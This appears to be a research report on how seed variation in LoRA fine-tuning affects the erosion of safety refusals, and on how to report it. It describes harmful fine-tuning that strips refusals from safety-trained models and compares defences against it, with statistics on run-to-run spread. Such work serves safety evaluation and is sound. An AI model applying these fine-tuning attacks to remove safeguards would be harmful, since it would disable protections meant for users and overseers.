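# Random-seed variation in LoRA fine-tuning that weakens safety refusals, and how to report it

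## Refusals, LoRA and random seeds: what is being measured

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request, usually one that the model's developer considers harmful. Models learn to refuse through training, and further training can weaken this behaviour. Much of that further training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. LoRA training involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. Repeating the same training with another seed may produce a model that refuses more or less often. The size of that difference matters when comparing two models, testing a safeguard, or deciding whether a fine-tuned model is fit for release.

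### How models learn to refuse, and how they stop

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers add safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a typical open recipe with two steps, supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Some of the prompts are harmful requests, a number of them disguised, and the good answer to those is a refusal. Direct preference optimization uses two answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative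 to the other.

Whether a model refuses depends on which words its weights make probable after a prompt; neither step installs a separate rule. The same weights determine everything else the model does, and fine-tuning changes them again. When the new data contain compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals can almost disappear. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six safety-trained models in this way. Each model declined at least 91% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards. Ordinary data with no harmful content can also weaken refusals, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found with two general-purpose instruction datasets in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

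In this report, a checkpoint is one saved set of model weights, and a run is one complete fine-tuning from a starting checkpoint.

### The LoRA update

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of that matrix. LoRA keeps *W* as it is and has the layer use

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in its place. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, define the parts as follows. *W* has n₁ rows and n₂ columns. *B* has n₁ rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and n₂ columns, so their product has the same shape as *W*. The number *r* is the rank, far smaller than n₁ or n₂, and α is a constant that scales the whole addition. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together make up the adapter. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a rank of 10, that means 20,000 trainable numbers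 instead of a million.

*A* and *B* need starting values. It makes sense for fine-tuning to begin from the model as it stands, so the product *BA* should be zero at the outset, and the obvious way to get that is to fill both matrices with zeros. But then nothing would ever happen. Write *G* for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix, and η for the step size. One step of plain gradient descent is then

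$$B \leftarrow B - \eta\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G.$$

*HRP* (2025), a paper on LoRA's starting values, gives the same equations in slightly different notation. Each matrix's update contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both start at zero, neither ever changes. If *A* starts at random values and *B* at zero, their product is still zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged before training, but *B* can change at the first step.

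The same equations show where the seed gets in. At the first step *A* stays put, because *B* is zero, and *B* becomes −η(α/r)*GA*ᵀ. Multiplying out, the layer's weights change by

$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G A^{\top}A.$$

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −η*G*. LoRA multiplies that change by *A*ᵀ*A*, which restricts it to *r* directions determined by the random draw of *A*. Two runs with the same data in the same order therefore differ after one step if their *A* matrices differ. Most people train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step and so changes the exact expression, but the first update to *B* still depends on *A*.

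Hugging Face's widely used adapter library sets *B* to zeros and *A* to random values by default, according to its documentation page *LoRA*. The reverse also works, but Hayou and colleagues found that a random *A* gives better results on average. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that both matrices can start at non-zero values, though this adds some initial noise to the weights, which fine-tuning then corrects. Other schemes take the starting values from the pretrained weights. One of them, PiSSA, uses the principal singular vectors of *W*, so when software computes these exactly, the seed does not change the starting matrices.

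Training may not erase the effect of the initial random draw. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters* (2024) reports that training *B* is critical, while an *A* left at its random values seems to suffice for strong performance. An adapter can apparently perform well within whatever directions the seed sets. However, this is performance on the task the adapter was trained for, and two adapters that are equally good at that task may weaken refusals by different amounts.

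### What a training seed fixes

Computers generate random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. In a LoRA run that sequence can settle several things:

- the starting values of the random matrix, usually *A*;
- the order in which training examples arrive, and so which examples share a batch;
- dropout, where training uses it, which switches off a random share of values at each step so that the model does not lean too heavily on any of them;
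- in some studies, which part of a larger data set the run trains on, and even which harmful requests the test contains.

A single seed does not always control both the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. Hugging Face's *Trainer* has a general seed, which defaults to 42, and a separate seed for data order, which falls back on the general seed if left blank. The general seed takes effect when training begins, so the documentation advises users whose model has randomly initialised parts to let the trainer create the model. Because an adapter is randomly initialised, a researcher who builds it beforehand without setting a seed for that step may wrongly believe that the general seed controls its starting values.

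Papers also differ in what they mean by the word.

| Study | Term | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | pretraining seed | starting weights and data order, together |
| Chang and colleagues | post-training seed | order of the training examples only |
| Fraser and colleagues | random seed | a fresh run on the same data with the same settings, after reshuffling |
| Lee and colleagues, *Refusal Localizes* | seed | LoRA starting values, batch order, training subset and, by default, test subset |

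The effect of the last row is visible in *Refusal Localizes*, where the unmodified Llama model refused between 92% and 96% of the test requests, depending on the seed. That model had not been fine-tuned and always gave its most probable answer, so the range very probably comes from the changing choice of test requests. The same effect contributes to any spread that Lee and colleagues report for fine-tuned models under the same default. For certain comparisons they used the same 50 requests for every seed, which removes the problem.

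In the clearest, narrow usage, a training seed fixes only the random choices inside a fine-tuning run, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, while the data and the test stay the same. The between-run spread is how much a rate varies across runs that differ only in the training seed. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation.

### Three rates

Researchers give a model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a judge label each answer. The judge may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. This procedure can produce three different numbers.

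The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines.

Refusal retention is the share of the model's original refusals that it still gives after fine-tuning. Measuring it requires testing the starting checkpoint on the same requests and comparing the responses request by request. The closest published measure is "relative repair" in *Refusal Localizes*, which is the refusal rate after an attempted repair divided by the clean model's refusal rate. Dividing two rates is easier, but the result can differ from retention because a fine-tuned model may refuse a few requests that the original answered.

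The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfills. Fraser and colleagues count a request as fulfilled when the model "provides substantial content that directly assists with the given unsafe instruction".

It is tempting to treat the harmful-compliance rate as one minus the refusal rate. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that two runs from the same checkpoint each answer the same 100 harmful requests:

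| Answer | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful help | 35 | 55 |
| Evasive: neither declines nor helps | 15 | 5 |
| Incoherent | 10 | 0 |

Both runs have a refusal rate of 0.40, but the harmful-compliance rate is 0.35 in Run A and 0.55 in Run B. A researcher who looked only at refusals would conclude that the seed made no difference. One who counted every non-refusal as harmful compliance would get 0.60 for both runs, overstating the harm by 25 percentage points in Run A and 5 in Run B.

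If the starting checkpoint declined 80 of the 100 requests, and Run A declines 36 of those 80 plus four that the checkpoint answered, then Run A's refusal retention is 36/80, or 0.45. The ratio of the two refusal rates is 40/80, or 0.50. Run A's refusal rate also depends on whether its ten incoherent answers are counted. Chang and colleagues discard such answers before computing a rate, which would make Run A's rate 40/90, or 0.44.

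Retention is also unstable when a model refused few requests before fine-tuning. *Refusal Localizes* excludes one Mistral model because that model refused only 16% to 18% of the requests before fine-tuning.

Evasive answers do occur in real data. Lee and colleagues had 91,090 answers to harmful requests, each with a refusal label from phrase matching and a safety label from a classifier named Llama Guard. The two labels disagreed on 9,653 answers, a little over a tenth. In 8,917 of these cases, the answer matched no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. Such answers typically repeat the request and remark that it is illegal, or suggest being kind to people online instead. The other 736 answers contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier rated them unsafe.

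Because of such answers, the refusal rate can miss much of the variation between runs. *Refusal Localizes* tested a protective measure that keeps some of the model's layers fixed during fine-tuning. On one model, OLMo-2-13B, the share of answers rated unsafe ranged from 0.23 to 0.63 across three runs with the measure, against 0.89 to 0.95 without it. The measure therefore reduced harmful answers, but by an amount that depended heavily on the run. The refusal rate stayed at or below 0.01 in all three runs with the measure, so judged by that rate alone, the measure would appear to have failed completely, with no difference between seeds.

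Another problem is that a paper may measure the two rates on different tests. In *SKIN-DEEP*, a study of how fragile refusals are, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates on one set of requests and harmful-compliance rates on another, with different judges. They state that the two rates are therefore not complements.

A binary label for harmful compliance shows how often a model goes along with harmful requests, but less about how bad the results are. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a request for political insults to use on a relative. One fine-tuned model produced a bland remark about the economy and another a string of abuse, and the study's judge marked both as fulfilling the request. A separate tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the first answer 0.040 and the second 0.899.

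### Where chance enters

A measured refusal rate is the end of a long chain, and random choices affect it at five levels.

1. The pretraining run. Two pretraining runs on the same corpus can differ in their starting weights and in the order of the text. Chang and colleagues compared three such runs for each of 25 corpora, after the same safety training, and found that the models gave way to noticeably different disguised requests.

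2. Safety training. The same base model can go through the same safety training with its examples in another order. In the study by Chang and colleagues this accounted for an estimated 19% of the variance between models in how often they failed to refuse, against 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the choice of corpus.

3. The fine-tuning run. Starting from one finished, safety-trained checkpoint, the training seed sets the adapter's starting values, the order of the data and whatever else the researcher has tied to it.

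4. The sampled answer. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words. At a setting known as temperature zero it always takes the most probable one; at higher temperatures the software draws at random, and a sampling seed fixes the draws. Fraser and colleagues put the same questions to the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7 and got a different score each time. In one case a model scolded the user for a racist request and on another attempt complied with it.

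5. The judge. A language model that acts as judge may itself sample its verdicts. Fraser and colleagues ran theirs at temperature zero, which prevents that but leaves its errors in place, and human labels do not settle everything either. When two of the authors of the study by Chang and colleagues independently labelled 1,200 answers as refusals or not, their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give.

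Random-seed variation in LoRA fine-tuning belongs to the third level, the fine-tuning run. To isolate it, a researcher keeps the starting checkpoint, data, settings, test requests and judge the same and changes only the training seed. The researcher also generates answers at temperature zero or takes enough samples per request to average out the randomness in the answers. Fraser and colleagues used temperature zero in part of their study. They trained five models for each combination of base model and data set, and they attribute any difference in score at temperature zero to the training seed. At temperature 0.7, randomness in the answers added to the variation. Even with everything but the seed held fixed and the temperature at zero, hardware can make two runs with the same seed differ slightly.

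Researchers who agree on these definitions can still disagree about how many fine-tuning runs a claim needs. One view is that a single run is enough when refusals almost disappear, because no plausible variation between runs could reverse the conclusion. A second view is that a single run is one draw from a distribution, so only repeated runs can measure the effect of fine-tuning. A third view is that only the worst run matters, since someone who wants a model without refusals can train several and keep the one that refuses least.

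## The view that one run is enough when refusals vanish almost completely

One case is enough to show that something can happen. If a developer states that a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning, and one fine-tuned copy then answers nearly every harmful request, the statement is false whatever further runs show. Even if only one seed in a hundred produced such a model, that model would exist, and anyone who had it could copy it.

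*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) provides some of the early evidence that refusals can almost vanish. Its fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter chat model refused 5 of 520 harmful requests on one test and 5 of 783 on another, less than 1% on each. The paper reports no repeat of the training with another seed.

Another argument rests on the size of the effect, and medicine has a well-developed version of it. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) proposed comparing a treatment's effect with how much the condition changes on its own. In one of their cases, a child had a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blew into the child's mouth while someone blocked the other nostril, and the bead came loose within seconds. Assuming the bead had been stuck for two hours,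 Glasziou and colleagues put the rate of removal during the treatment at 1,440 times the rate before it. They suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, provided chance alone would produce the result less than 1% of the time.

A saved checkpoint gives practically the same answers at temperature zero from one month to the next, so if it refused 95% of requests before fine-tuning and its fine-tuned copy refuses 1%, the fine-tuning run caused the change. The seed may have contributed, but only as part of that run.

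### How the fall compares with the spread between runs

Published differences between seeds are small compared with a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for two models trained on several tasks in sequence, with three seeds for one task order. After ordinary training, the harmful-compliance rate averaged 75.3% on a Mistral model and 41.0% on a Llama model, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points. Across the four training objectives compared, the standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. The widest gap Fraser and colleagues found among five seeds was 9 points.

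Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the rates follow a normal distribution and the estimate is 2.5 points, the true standard deviation could be as high as 16 points. A fall of 94 points would still be about six times that.

The best direct support comes from *Refusal Localizes*, where Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds on each of six checkpoints from four model families. These are the results at the strongest LoRA fine-tuning they tested, with each range covering the three seeds:

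| Checkpoint | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Share of answers rated unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.89–0.94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00 | 0.87–0.96 |

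All 18 runs ended with a refusal rate of 0.06 or below. Even the lowest rate before fine-tuning is about 15 times the highest rate after it, which is above the threshold of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues suggest. The seed in this study also changed the training and test subsets, so the result held across different data subsets as well as different starting values and data order.

Two checks make it unlikely that the low rates are an artifact of scoring. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it was coherent, so garbled refusals from a badly damaged model might have been missed. They rescored the answers without this condition and again with a stricter one, and the rates agreed to within 0.03. They also tried three sets of harmful requests, using the same requests for every seed. Over 12 runs on three of the checkpoints, the average refusal rate fell from between 0.88 and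 0.96, depending on the set, to 0.01 or less on every set.

The 18 runs are very clear evidence that strong fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and any one of them would have led to the same conclusion.

### Why agreement near zero says little about weaker fine-tuning

The seeds agree closely partly because a refusal rate cannot go below zero. Once fine-tuning has brought every run's rate close to zero, the rates look alike even if fine-tuning weakened refusals more in some runs than in others.

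Suppose that a run's refusal rate depends on an underlying score *s* through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and that two seeds give scores 2 apart. If fine-tuning removes nearly all refusals, with scores of −4 and −6, the refusal rates are 1.8% and 0.2%, and nobody would notice the difference on a test of 100 requests. If weaker fine-tuning gives scores of 1 and −1, the same 2-point difference produces visibly different refusal rates of 73% and 27%.

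Ratios exaggerate small differences when rates are near zero. The Tulu runs ended with refusal rates from 0.01 to 0.06, a sixfold difference that amounts to five requests in a hundred. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which compares two seeds for each of three ways of training a model to control its refusals, leaves out relative measures of spread for this reason. The largest difference between its seeds was 0.023 in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, and 0.080 in the rate of refusals of harmless requests on a standard test. A fall of 0.9 is much larger than either difference, but an improvement of two or three percentage points is not, so a single run would be poor evidence for it.

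Lee and colleagues also ran a sweep of 90 fine-tuning runs, covering the six checkpoints at five strengths with three seeds each. They treated a refusal rate above 0.20 after fine-tuning as a failure to remove refusals, so "collapse" here means a rate of 0.20 or less. Refusals did not collapse in 18 of the 90 runs, all at the two weakest strengths. They collapsed in all 54 runs at the three stronger ones.

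At the two weakest strengths, half of the 36 runs collapsed. Much of this variation was between checkpoints. Of the 12 combinations of checkpoint and strength, five collapsed with every seed and five with none. In the other two, one run in three collapsed on OLMo-2-13B at the weakest strength, and two in three on Qwen2.5-14B at the second weakest. A researcher who ran either of these two combinations only once could have reported that refusals collapsed or that they held, depending on the seed.

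The counts show that runs can all agree at the strongest setting and still disagree at weaker ones. They do not show how far apart the disagreeing runs were, since rates of 0.19 and 0.21 would fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. They also do not show whether the disagreement came from the starting values and data order or from the choice of training examples.

The results for OLMo-2-13B are another reason for caution. In the sweep, all three runs collapsed at the second-weakest strength. In a separate set of runs for another experiment, Lee and colleagues got no collapse on that checkpoint at either of the two weakest strengths. The two experiments used different numbers of test requests and may have differed in other ways, so the seed may not be the whole explanation. Still, someone who had seen only the three collapses would probably have expected another run at that strength to collapse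 too.

### What *k* collapses in *k* runs establish

It is possible to put a number on how much three agreeing runs show. Take one checkpoint and one way of fine-tuning it, and let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen seed produces a collapse. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *k* of them collapse is *p*ᵏ. The 95% lower limit on *p* is the value at which this outcome would have only a 5% chance:

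$$p^k = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/k}.$$

Any smaller *p* would make *k* collapses in a row rarer than that.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive a corresponding upper limit for small medical trials. When none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its true rate is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for a 95% limit. Their formula leads to this one if the event that never occurred is a run keeping its refusals.

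| Runs, all of which collapsed | 95% lower limit on the probability of collapse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |

Three collapses out of three are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails to produce a collapse on most seeds. The lower limit passes one half only after five collapses in a row, and reaches 0.90 only after 29. The formula does not include the size of the fall, so a run that ends at 0.00 counts the same as one that ends at 0.19.

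Likewise, if a model still refuses after each of three runs, the probability that a run makes refusals collapse could still be as high as 0.63. Carter and Woolson caution against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm, and the same caution applies when a model's refusals survive a few fine-tuning runs.

The 18 runs in the table of results can be counted together, with some care, as prior evidence for relying on a single run. If the probability of collapse differs between checkpoints, the chance that all 18 runs collapse is the product of the separate probabilities, which is never larger than the average probability raised to the 18th power. So 0.05^(1/18), or 0.85, is a valid lower limit on the average across these six checkpoints. The limit for any single checkpoint is still 0.37, and neither figure covers a seventh checkpoint unless there is reason to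 think it resembles the six.

### Can happen, usually happens, happens to this degree

The disagreement over single runs is easier to settle if we distinguish three claims: that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, that it usually does, and that it lowers the refusal rate by a particular amount.

One run is enough to show that fine-tuning can remove almost all refusals, provided that the starting checkpoint refused before fine-tuning and the judge labelled the answers correctly. Running a second seed would not test either condition. The claim is limited to the checkpoint and the kind of fine-tuning that the researcher used.

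"It usually happens" is a claim about the share of seeds that produce the effect, which statisticians call its prevalence. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, test for an effect within each participant and use the proportion who show it to estimate how common it is in the population. Here each run takes the place of a participant. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* states that the method cannot work with data from only one participant. By the calculation above, one collapse rules out only probabilities of collapse below 0.05.

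A correct finding that an effect can occur may still be a poor guide to whether the next run will show it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences. This effect is different from the loss of refusals, but it too was already in the literature. The attempt used five models with five seeds each, and fewer than 20% of the 25 runs produced a measurable transfer. The failures varied from model to model, so the seed was not the only cause.

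Glasziou and colleagues point out that a single striking success, like the removal of the bead from the child's nostril, probably overstates how well a treatment works, because people tend to report successes and forget failures. In the one case series they found, the technique worked in 15 of 19 children. They thought this good enough to recommend it, but the success rate was lower than the first child's case suggested.

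Results from LoRA training on another task show that one run can be a misleading guide to the usual outcome. Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, trained a small model to choose the right software function for a request, partly by imitating a larger model. With one training method, five seeds gave accuracies of 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. With another, two of three runs trained normally and the third scored 0.9%, giving a standard deviation of 48.7 points. The seed controlled the starting values and the data order, while the data stayed the same. It is therefore not safe to assume in general that a very large effect must exceed any plausible spread between seeds. The assumption does hold for refusals under strong fine-tuning, which we know because Lee and colleagues repeated the runs and found no exceptions. Even so, running a few seeds may leave the failure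 rate very uncertain. One failure in three runs gives a 95% interval from under 1% to about 91%.

Claiming that fine-tuning reduces refusals to a particular degree requires still more evidence. The refusal rate of a single run's model can be measured very precisely. If the model refuses 5 of 500 requests, the 95% interval for its refusal rate on similar requests is roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. Testing more requests would narrow this interval, but it would still leave out the variation between training runs. An average over several runs can also mislead, because a mean refusal rate of 0.50 could come from runs that all refuse half the requests or from a set in which half the runs refuse everything and half refuse nothing.

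The degree of harm can also remain uncertain even when refusals have clearly declined, as in the OLMo-2-13B runs that kept some layers fixed. Lee and colleagues found the same when they changed all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. On Llama-2-7b-chat, three seeds left refusal rates between 0.01 and 0.13, while the unsafe share ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Any one of those runs would have shown that fine-tuning can remove most refusals, but its estimate of how often the resulting model gives harmful answers could have been off by 34 percentage points.

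## The view that only repeated runs give a measurement

A researcher who trains one model and measures its refusal rate learns about that model. But people usually want to know something broader, such as what a certain kind of fine-tuning does to refusals, or which of two defences (training methods meant to keep refusals in place under later fine-tuning) works better. Proponents of repeated runs argue that these questions can't be answered from a single run, because it doesn't show how much the result would differ with another seed.

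Comparisons suffer most, since both sides vary. Suppose that the average harmful-compliance rates under two defences differ by δ, and that under each defence the rate varies between runs with standard deviation σ. A researcher who makes one run with each will see a difference that averages δ but has a standard deviation of √2σ. With *k* runs for each defence, and rates that follow a normal distribution, the probability that the worse defence has the better average is

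$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

| True difference | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 36% | 27% | 21% |
| 1σ | 24% | 11% | 6% |
| 2σ | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 3σ | 1.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A difference of three times the spread across seeds (σ) seldom reverses in a single-run comparison, so one run can be enough when refusals vanish. A difference about the size of σ reverses in roughly one such comparison out of four. Telling which case applies requires an estimate of σ, which takes repeated runs.

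### Ordinary fine-tuning with five seeds

The most direct study of this problem is by Fraser and colleagues, who presented it at a workshop on language-model security in August 2025. They had meant to reduce the damage that fine-tuning does to safety, but found that they first needed to know whether two models' safety scores could be compared.

Fraser and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, not training aimed at refusals. They used versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two datasets of general questions and tasks with answers, that contained no safety-related questions, and they cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly. The two open models were Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions, so it is unclear how much safety training the starting models had.

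Each run used LoRA and made five passes through the data, saving a checkpoint after each. Two models, two datasets, five seeds and five passes make 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment on Llama brought the total to 150. The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, including insults, fraud and unqualified medical advice. The benchmark's own judge is a language model whose labels had agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, and the resulting score is a harmful-compliance rate.

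The rate rose substantially after fine-tuning for both models and both datasets, so one run would have been enough to find the direction of the effect. Its size was less certain, because after four passes through Dolly the Llama model's rate was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

The 9-point gap appears to come from answers sampled at temperature 0.7, so it mixes the effect of the training seed with chance in the answers. If each of the 440 requests had the same 0.775 chance of a harmful answer, the rate would vary between rounds of sampling with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and five rounds would span a little under 5 points on average. The true figure is lower because real requests differ, and those that a model almost always or almost never fulfils add hardly any noise. Sampling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. But this was the largest gap among 20 combinations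 of model, dataset and number of passes, so it probably overstates the typical one.

Fraser and colleagues scored each model five times at temperature 0.7. Fine-tuning had made the models less safe, and it also made their safety harder to measure, because the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Averaged over five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models always gave harmful help more often at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. But the Llama ranges across seeds overlapped a good deal between the two temperatures, and Fraser and colleagues point out that someone who had trained only one model might have reached a different conclusion about the effect of temperature.

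Overlapping ranges do not quite establish this, because a researcher with one model would naturally test it at both temperatures. Suppose one seed gives rates of 0.74 at temperature zero and 0.77 at 0.7, and another gives 0.78 and 0.81. The ranges overlap, but both models show the same 3-point rise, so a researcher with either one would have reached the right answer. How often a single run would mislead depends on how much the difference between temperatures varies from run to run, which cannot be calculated from a separate range for each temperature. Fraser and colleagues claim only that a reversal is possible, and their data allow for that.

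The five seeds also helped address a disagreement between earlier studies. One found slightly fewer harmful answers after the fifth pass through the data than after the first, and another found that harmful answers generally increased with more passes. Fraser and colleagues note that cost usually limits researchers in this area to one run per experiment, which makes it hard to tell whether such a conflict comes from the data or from chance. In their own averages, the rate of harmful answers either kept rising or stayed at its raised level for all four combinations of model and dataset.

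### Self-generated answers and a closed model

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from the data's content or from LoRA fine-tuning itself. They kept the questions from both datasets, had the original Llama model write its own answers, and fine-tuned it on those, again with five seeds. The harmful-compliance rate ended far below its level with the datasets' answers. On the Dolly questions, it fell below the starting model's rate after one pass and later rose slightly above it.

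The adapters in this experiment still had random starting values and the data order was still random, but neither did much harm when the answers contained little that was new to the model. So the content or style of the new answers seems to be the main cause of the damage. The small improvement after one pass would also be hard to trust from a single run.

The results differed again for GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's website. Over five seeds on Alpaca, the fine-tuned models were on average safer than the original, with large variation at both temperatures. OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method, which may not be LoRA. Its logs record a check against usage policies before a new model becomes available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that extra safety measures operate during fine-tuning or when the model answers. The finding that fine-tuning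 made models less safe in every case therefore applies only to the two open models and the original datasets.

Partway through Fraser and colleagues' work with the closed model, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test requests ask for political persuasion. They finished the seed comparison with the other 430 requests. One fine-tuning run cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they repeated only the Alpaca runs with different seeds.

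### Two defences that changed places

Fraser and colleagues consider repeated runs especially important in papers meant to show that one model is safer than another, or that one protective measure is more effective than another. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*.

Their defence, BECON, adjusts a model's weights before release so that the loss on harmful answers is nearly flat around them and curves very unevenly. This slows later attempts to reduce that loss by gradient descent. They compared BECON with other defences, including RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations to leave less for harmful fine-tuning to recover. They protected a Llama-2-7B model with each defence, fine-tuned it with LoRA on purely harmful data, and measured the share of answers to 699 malicious questions that a classifier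 flagged as harmful.

To save computing time, Nguyen and colleagues used one seed for their main comparison, which covered attacks of several lengths and step sizes. They then ran both defences with two more seeds in two of these settings, where RepNoise had the lower harmful-compliance rate.

| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
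| Longer training | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| Longer training | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Larger steps | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Larger steps | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

RepNoise looks better than BECON with seed 1, by 12 points in one setting and 25 in the other, but BECON looks better in both settings with seeds 2 and 3, by 9 to 20 points. The main tables included only seed 1, so anyone reading only those tables would have concluded that RepNoise was clearly the better defence against these two attacks.

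The three-seed averages discredit the original ranking but do not firmly establish the opposite order. With longer training, BECON's average is 6.8 points lower, but the difference has a standard error of about 8.6 points because RepNoise varies so much. With larger steps, the averages are less than a point apart.

The choice of settings to repeat also matters. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two settings they repeated as the ones in which RepNoise did better, but their main tables contain two more, in which RepNoise's rates were 43.35 against BECON's 50.21 and 52.36 against 54.79. They repeated neither of those, nor any setting in which BECON was ahead. If researchers rerun only the comparisons that their own method lost, they will tend to remove the luck that favoured the competitor and keep the luck that favoured them. For example, BECON's 12-point lead under the shortest attack (1.00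 against 13.02) is smaller than RepNoise's standard deviation in either of the repeated settings. RepNoise's results may vary less under a short attack, but nobody has checked.

Seeds 2 and 3 do not have this problem, because their results were not used to choose the settings. Averaged over those two seeds, the rates with longer training are 40.6 for RepNoise and 24.6 for BECON, and the rates with larger steps are 44.2 and 33.0. This is better evidence for BECON than the three-seed averages, though it comes from only two runs per defence.

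The two defences also had very different spreads, although they protected the same model against the same attacks. An estimate of σ for one defence may therefore be useless for another. In the main results, RepNoise's rate with seed 1 stayed between 13% and 16% for the three shortest attacks and jumped to 43% at the next length. With seeds 2 and 3, it had already reached 44% and 37% at the third length. RepNoise may have varied so much because its protection fails rather suddenly in every run, but earlier in some than in others, so a test near that point measures some runs before the jump and some after it. In an earlier re-test, other researchers also found that RepNoise's protection could fail when they repeated an attack.

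Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether they repeated only the attack with each new seed or also the training that installs the defence. If they repeated both, part of the spread comes from differences between the protected starting checkpoints, so the figures do not measure variation in the later fine-tuning alone.

The seed made little difference in another experiment in the same paper. Nguyen and colleagues tested a reduced version of BECON on a Qwen model fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary tasks and harmful examples. Across three ordinary tasks, the harmful-compliance rate averaged between 3.6% and 7.3%, with standard deviations from 0.9 to 1.5 points. The reduction compared with an unprotected model was at least seven times the standard deviation on every task, so one run would have led to the same conclusion.

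### Two identical runs and ten test requests

Repeating a run helps little if the test is too small to detect a difference. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined two existing defences, Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine trains a model to withstand disturbances in its internal representations. Booster simulates a harmful weight update during training and reduces its effect. After harmful fine-tuning, a model with the combined defence refused 20% of the test requests, compared with 30% for Vaccine alone and 50% for Booster alone.

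Akram and colleagues later retrained the combined defence with identical settings as part of another experiment. This time the model refused 40% of the test requests. The test had ten requests, so the 20-point difference between the two runs was two answers.

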